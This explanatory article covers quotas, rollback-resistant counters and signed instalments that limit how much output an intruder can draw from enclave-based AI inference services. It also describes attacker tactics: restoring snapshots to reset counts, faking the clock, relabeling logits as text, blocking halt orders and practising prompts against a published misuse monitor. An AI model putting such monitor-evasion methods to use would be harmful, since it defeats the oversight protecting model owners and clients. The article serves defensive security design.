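*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) gives an example in which a client may receive token probabilities 100 times. After the system has made the 100th release and refused the 101st, the attacker restores a snapshot of the machine from when the software had counted only 20. If the count were in ordinary storage, it would return to 20 and the attacker would get 80 more releases, but it stays at 100 in storage that the snapshot doesn't affect.

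Such storage could be a hardware counter that only goes up, or a separate trusted machine that keeps the counts for many enclaves. VECODI uses storage that only the protected part of its chip can reach. Larger systems may have nothing comparable, since some current enclaves lack persistent storage, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. They raise this as a problem for encryption keys, but it applies equally to counts. They mention an enclave that stays on permanently and keeps its secrets in encrypted memory, but the host can still switch it off. After a restart, the enclave should therefore treat every balance as zero until the owner signs a new one.

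If the enclave updated the count only after sending an answer, an intruder could collect the answer and cut the power before the update. If it updates the count first, an honest client can lose tokens in a crash without receiving an answer. Das does not specify a recovery method but requires that a failure never restore tokens the client may already have spent. The enclave could keep the encrypted answer and resend the same copy on request without deducting more tokens.

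A large service runs many enclaves, and an intruder could send requests to all of them before the enclaves compare counts. Das solves this by dividing each client's allowance into separate portions. A client with 5 million tokens a day and ten machines would get 500,000 on each, so the machines wouldn't have to exchange counts for every request. But one portion can run out while others go unused. An enclave can also reserve 10,000 tokens at a time instead of writing to protected storage after every token. A crash would then lose at most the unused part of the reservation.

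Daily quotas also require a clock that the intruder can't change. If the enclave gets the time from the host, the intruder can report a new day every minute and reset the quota each time. VECODI avoids this by setting a total that only the provider's signature can raise.

### What remains for the intruder

With these checks in place, an intruder on the host can't submit prompts as the bank or read the answers to the bank's own prompts. He can still delay or drop requests and see when they arrive and how large they are. He may also see which model each request goes to, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted inference service.

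An intruder who sees a burst of long requests from the bank at three in the morning might infer that its security team has found something. He could then delay those requests while he finishes his work, and the bank might not be able to tell whether the server was just busy.

Cohere includes the client's computer among the things that a customer must trust. An intruder there can write a prompt and have the bank's software sign it, much as intruders used Adobe's build server to get malware signed. If the client's private key is kept in a hardware token, he can't copy it, but he can still get signatures from the token while he controls the computer. Requiring a touch for each signature would restrict him further, but would be impractical for an automated agent. Without that requirement, he can use the model until the programmer's quota runs out.

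### How the published designs differ

Another approach is to give an intruder fewer ways to reach the host. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities designed to reach SL5. Each facility would have strict internal boundaries and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the protocols between its parts meet their specifications.

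| Design | Who decides what to allow | Where the count is | What exists | What the authors exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The model's owner, when releasing the key to the weights | No count per client | Design principles, without measurements | Training and fine-tuning |
| VECODI (Kiri and colleagues) | The model's provider, by signing a limit | Protected storage on the chip | A measured prototype | Physical attacks, denial of service, how to choose the limit |
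| Internet draft (Das) | The provider's policy, checked before each release | Any protected storage that resists rollback | A demonstration in Python | Distillation from ordinary answers, insiders with full control, stolen keys |
| RAND | Not specified in the summary | None mentioned in the summary | A proposal for prototypes and pilots | Most general uses |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each time an enclave obtains the key to the weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline until an enclave needs it. But once an enclave has the key, it can answer any number of requests, just as an activated key at DigiNotar could sign any number of certificates.

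Das's document is an internet draft, a working paper for the IETF, which develops internet standards. The current version, 03, is dated 6 September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027. It is an individual submission with "informational" status, so it is not an IETF standard. Das submitted a patent disclosure for the draft's first version on 31 August (IETF, 2026), so anyone who builds the system may need a licence.

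The accompanying program passed all 14 of its tests, including one in which several requests competed for the last unit of a budget. But it stores the count in an ordinary database, so restoring an old disk image would reset the count. The program reports that it has no rollback protection. Das did not test it with an enclave or a graphics processor, and does not estimate how much it would slow a commercial service.

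The draft concentrates on output richer than ordinary answers, such as logits. Das acknowledges that most known distillation has used ordinary text, which the design doesn't restrict. An owner could apply the same counting to text. Either way, the protected code itself has to determine what kind of output it is releasing. If it relies on a label from a program the intruder controls, he can label logits as ordinary text and avoid the stricter limit.

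RAND says developers could build the secure facilities it describes today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a consultant, outlines a similar facility with no networking and few staff on site. Its users would have to accept delays and intermittent service.

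Such a facility would be much harder to break into than an ordinary data centre. But it would still have to accept prompts from somebody, and an intruder who had taken over that person's computer could send his own prompts. A quota would therefore be useful even there.

Where the count is kept is especially important when a customer runs the host. NVIDIA describes a setup where a model provider protects its weights and release policy while the model runs on infrastructure the customer controls. A customer who wanted to exceed the limit could change a count stored on the host, so the count has to stay inside the seal or with the provider.

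### How much a quota lets through

If Q is each client's daily quota, n is the number of compromised clients and d is the number of days before the owner cuts them off, the most an intruder can take is

L = Q × n × d.

If each client has a quota of 5 million tokens a day, an intruder who controls three clients can collect 450 million tokens in 30 days, or about 1.8 gigabytes of text. A host that produces 10,000 tokens a second would generate 26 billion in the same time, so the quota reduces the most the intruder can collect about 58-fold. The 450 million tokens are 7% of the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of supervised data for DeepSeek's R1. To collect that much in 30 days, the intruder would need 43 clients.

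Signed requests reduce n. Without them, an intruder on the host can use every client's quota. With 1,000 clients, the quotas total 150 billion tokens over 30 days, far more than the machine can produce, so they don't restrict him. With signed requests, controlling the host gives him no quota, and he has to break into clients one at a time.

He will often take less than the maximum. If the programmers at the three clients each use 2 million tokens a day, he can take 3 million from each without interfering with their work, for a total of 270 million. If he takes more, they will run out of tokens early and may report it.

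The formula is less useful when an attacker needs only a few answers. Outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks, and in that time one client with this quota could have used 70 million tokens.

### Noticing the intruder and cutting him off

The time before an intruder loses access includes the time it takes to notice him and the time it takes to stop him. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Three clients together using 15 million tokens a day at an even rate would use about 6,100 tokens in 35 seconds. Even if they used the full output of a machine that produces 10,000 tokens a second, they would get 350,000 tokens.

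Slow detection increases the loss far more. If the owner notices the intruder after three days instead of 30, the maximum loss falls by 405 million tokens. To speed up detection, the enclave can send each client a signed total of its usage, which the bank can compare with its own records. Somebody other than the compromised user has to make the comparison, since the intruder can change what appears on that user's screen.

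The totals won't reveal an intruder who only reads other people's traffic. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes another way to detect one. The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. The test can reveal that someone has read or misused a prompt, but it doesn't show how the secret leaked.

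An intruder who controls the host can block a halt order, because the order has to pass through the host to reach the enclave. OpenAI's 35 seconds may therefore not apply. In Das's draft, the owner can cancel unused permissions by moving to a new "security epoch", a version number that every valid permission must match. But an enclave that checks the epoch only at the start of a long session may keep answering under an old permission, and the draft sets no limit on how long this can last.

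The owner can keep control of each client's usage by issuing its quota in small instalments. For a quota of five million tokens a day, an hourly instalment is about 208,000 tokens. When a client has used its instalment, the enclave stops serving that client until it receives another signed by the owner. The owner signs the next instalment only after receiving the enclave's signed report on the last, so the intruder gains nothing by blocking messages. The owner can cut off a client by refusing to sign any more instalments, after which three compromised clients could use at most 625,000 more tokens in total.

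If quotas refill at midnight, an intruder could use one day's quota just before midnight and the next just after it, getting 10 million tokens from a single client in about 17 minutes on that machine. Instalments also prevent this, but honest clients lose service whenever the owner's signing system is unavailable.

### Approval by people and by budget

Requiring a person to approve every request would stop many intruders, but automated agents make requests too quickly for people to keep up. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can decide 960 in an eight-hour day. An agent that makes a request every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day, which would occupy nine reviewers, or 18 if two people must approve each one. The reviewers would probably also start approving requests without reading them carefully.

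Instead, a person can approve a whole job with a stated purpose, a token budget and an end date, and the enclave can count each request against that budget. Das allows such permissions, provided that nobody can use them outside their limits. An intruder could add his own requests to an approved job, but only until its budget ran out. In a facility like the one Comer and Young describe, where users already accept delays, people could review more requests individually.

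Quotas also burden heavy users. Suppose a typical client uses 200,000 tokens a day and the heaviest uses 4 million. A common quota of 5 million accommodates everyone, but an intruder with a typical client's key could use 24 times as much as the client does, on top of the client's own use, without exceeding it. If the limit were twice each client's recent use, the typical client would get 400,000. An intruder with three such clients' keys could then use at most 36 million tokens in 30 days instead of 450 million.

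A client with an unusually large project would have to ask for a temporary increase, which the owner could sign with an end date. Raising quotas automatically is risky because an intruder could increase his use a little each day until the limit was high enough. Kiri and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the model's provider, who knows the model best. Das warns against shared budgets, which let one client use up another's allowance, deliberately or by accident.

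### Encryption that hides misuse

End-to-end encryption also hides an intruder's prompts from any monitor on the host. This will affect more of the industry if large developers adopt such encryption. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses it.

Some services also conceal who sent a request. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that a relay can remove a client's internet address before passing on an encrypted request. The service then can't link the request to a particular user unless its operator cooperates with the relay's operator. This protocol is called Oblivious HTTP, and Cohere uses it too. A per-client quota seems to require the information that the relay removes.

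The enclave can count each client's requests without knowing the client's name, because it needs only a public key to tell clients apart. The host doesn't see the signature, which is inside the encrypted message. For stronger privacy, the owner could issue single-use tokens with blind signatures, which let the owner sign a token without seeing its serial number. The enclave could then check that a token was genuine and unused without learning who had received it. But the owner would find it harder to identify and cut off a compromised client.

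The enclave can also run the misuse monitor and report only its verdicts and token counts. If the owner requires these reports before signing the next instalment, an intruder on the host can't suppress them without losing access. But clients then have to trust the monitor, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out. They may reasonably worry that it sends out more than a verdict.

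Publishing the code would let outsiders check what it does. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that Cohere plans to release its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. However, an intruder can also study a published monitor and practise until his prompts get past it.

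In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave's program can be open to inspection while the model weights it loads remain secret. A monitor could use the same compromise, with public code and secret weights. Clients could then confirm what the monitor can send to the owner, but not which prompts would trigger it.

Investigators could learn little about a break-in from a verdict alone, so the enclave could also save encrypted transcripts that require two keys to open, one held by the model's owner and one by the bank's security team. An intruder with only the programmer's login couldn't open the transcripts or stop the two organisations from opening them. If he also controlled the host, he could delete any copies stored there.
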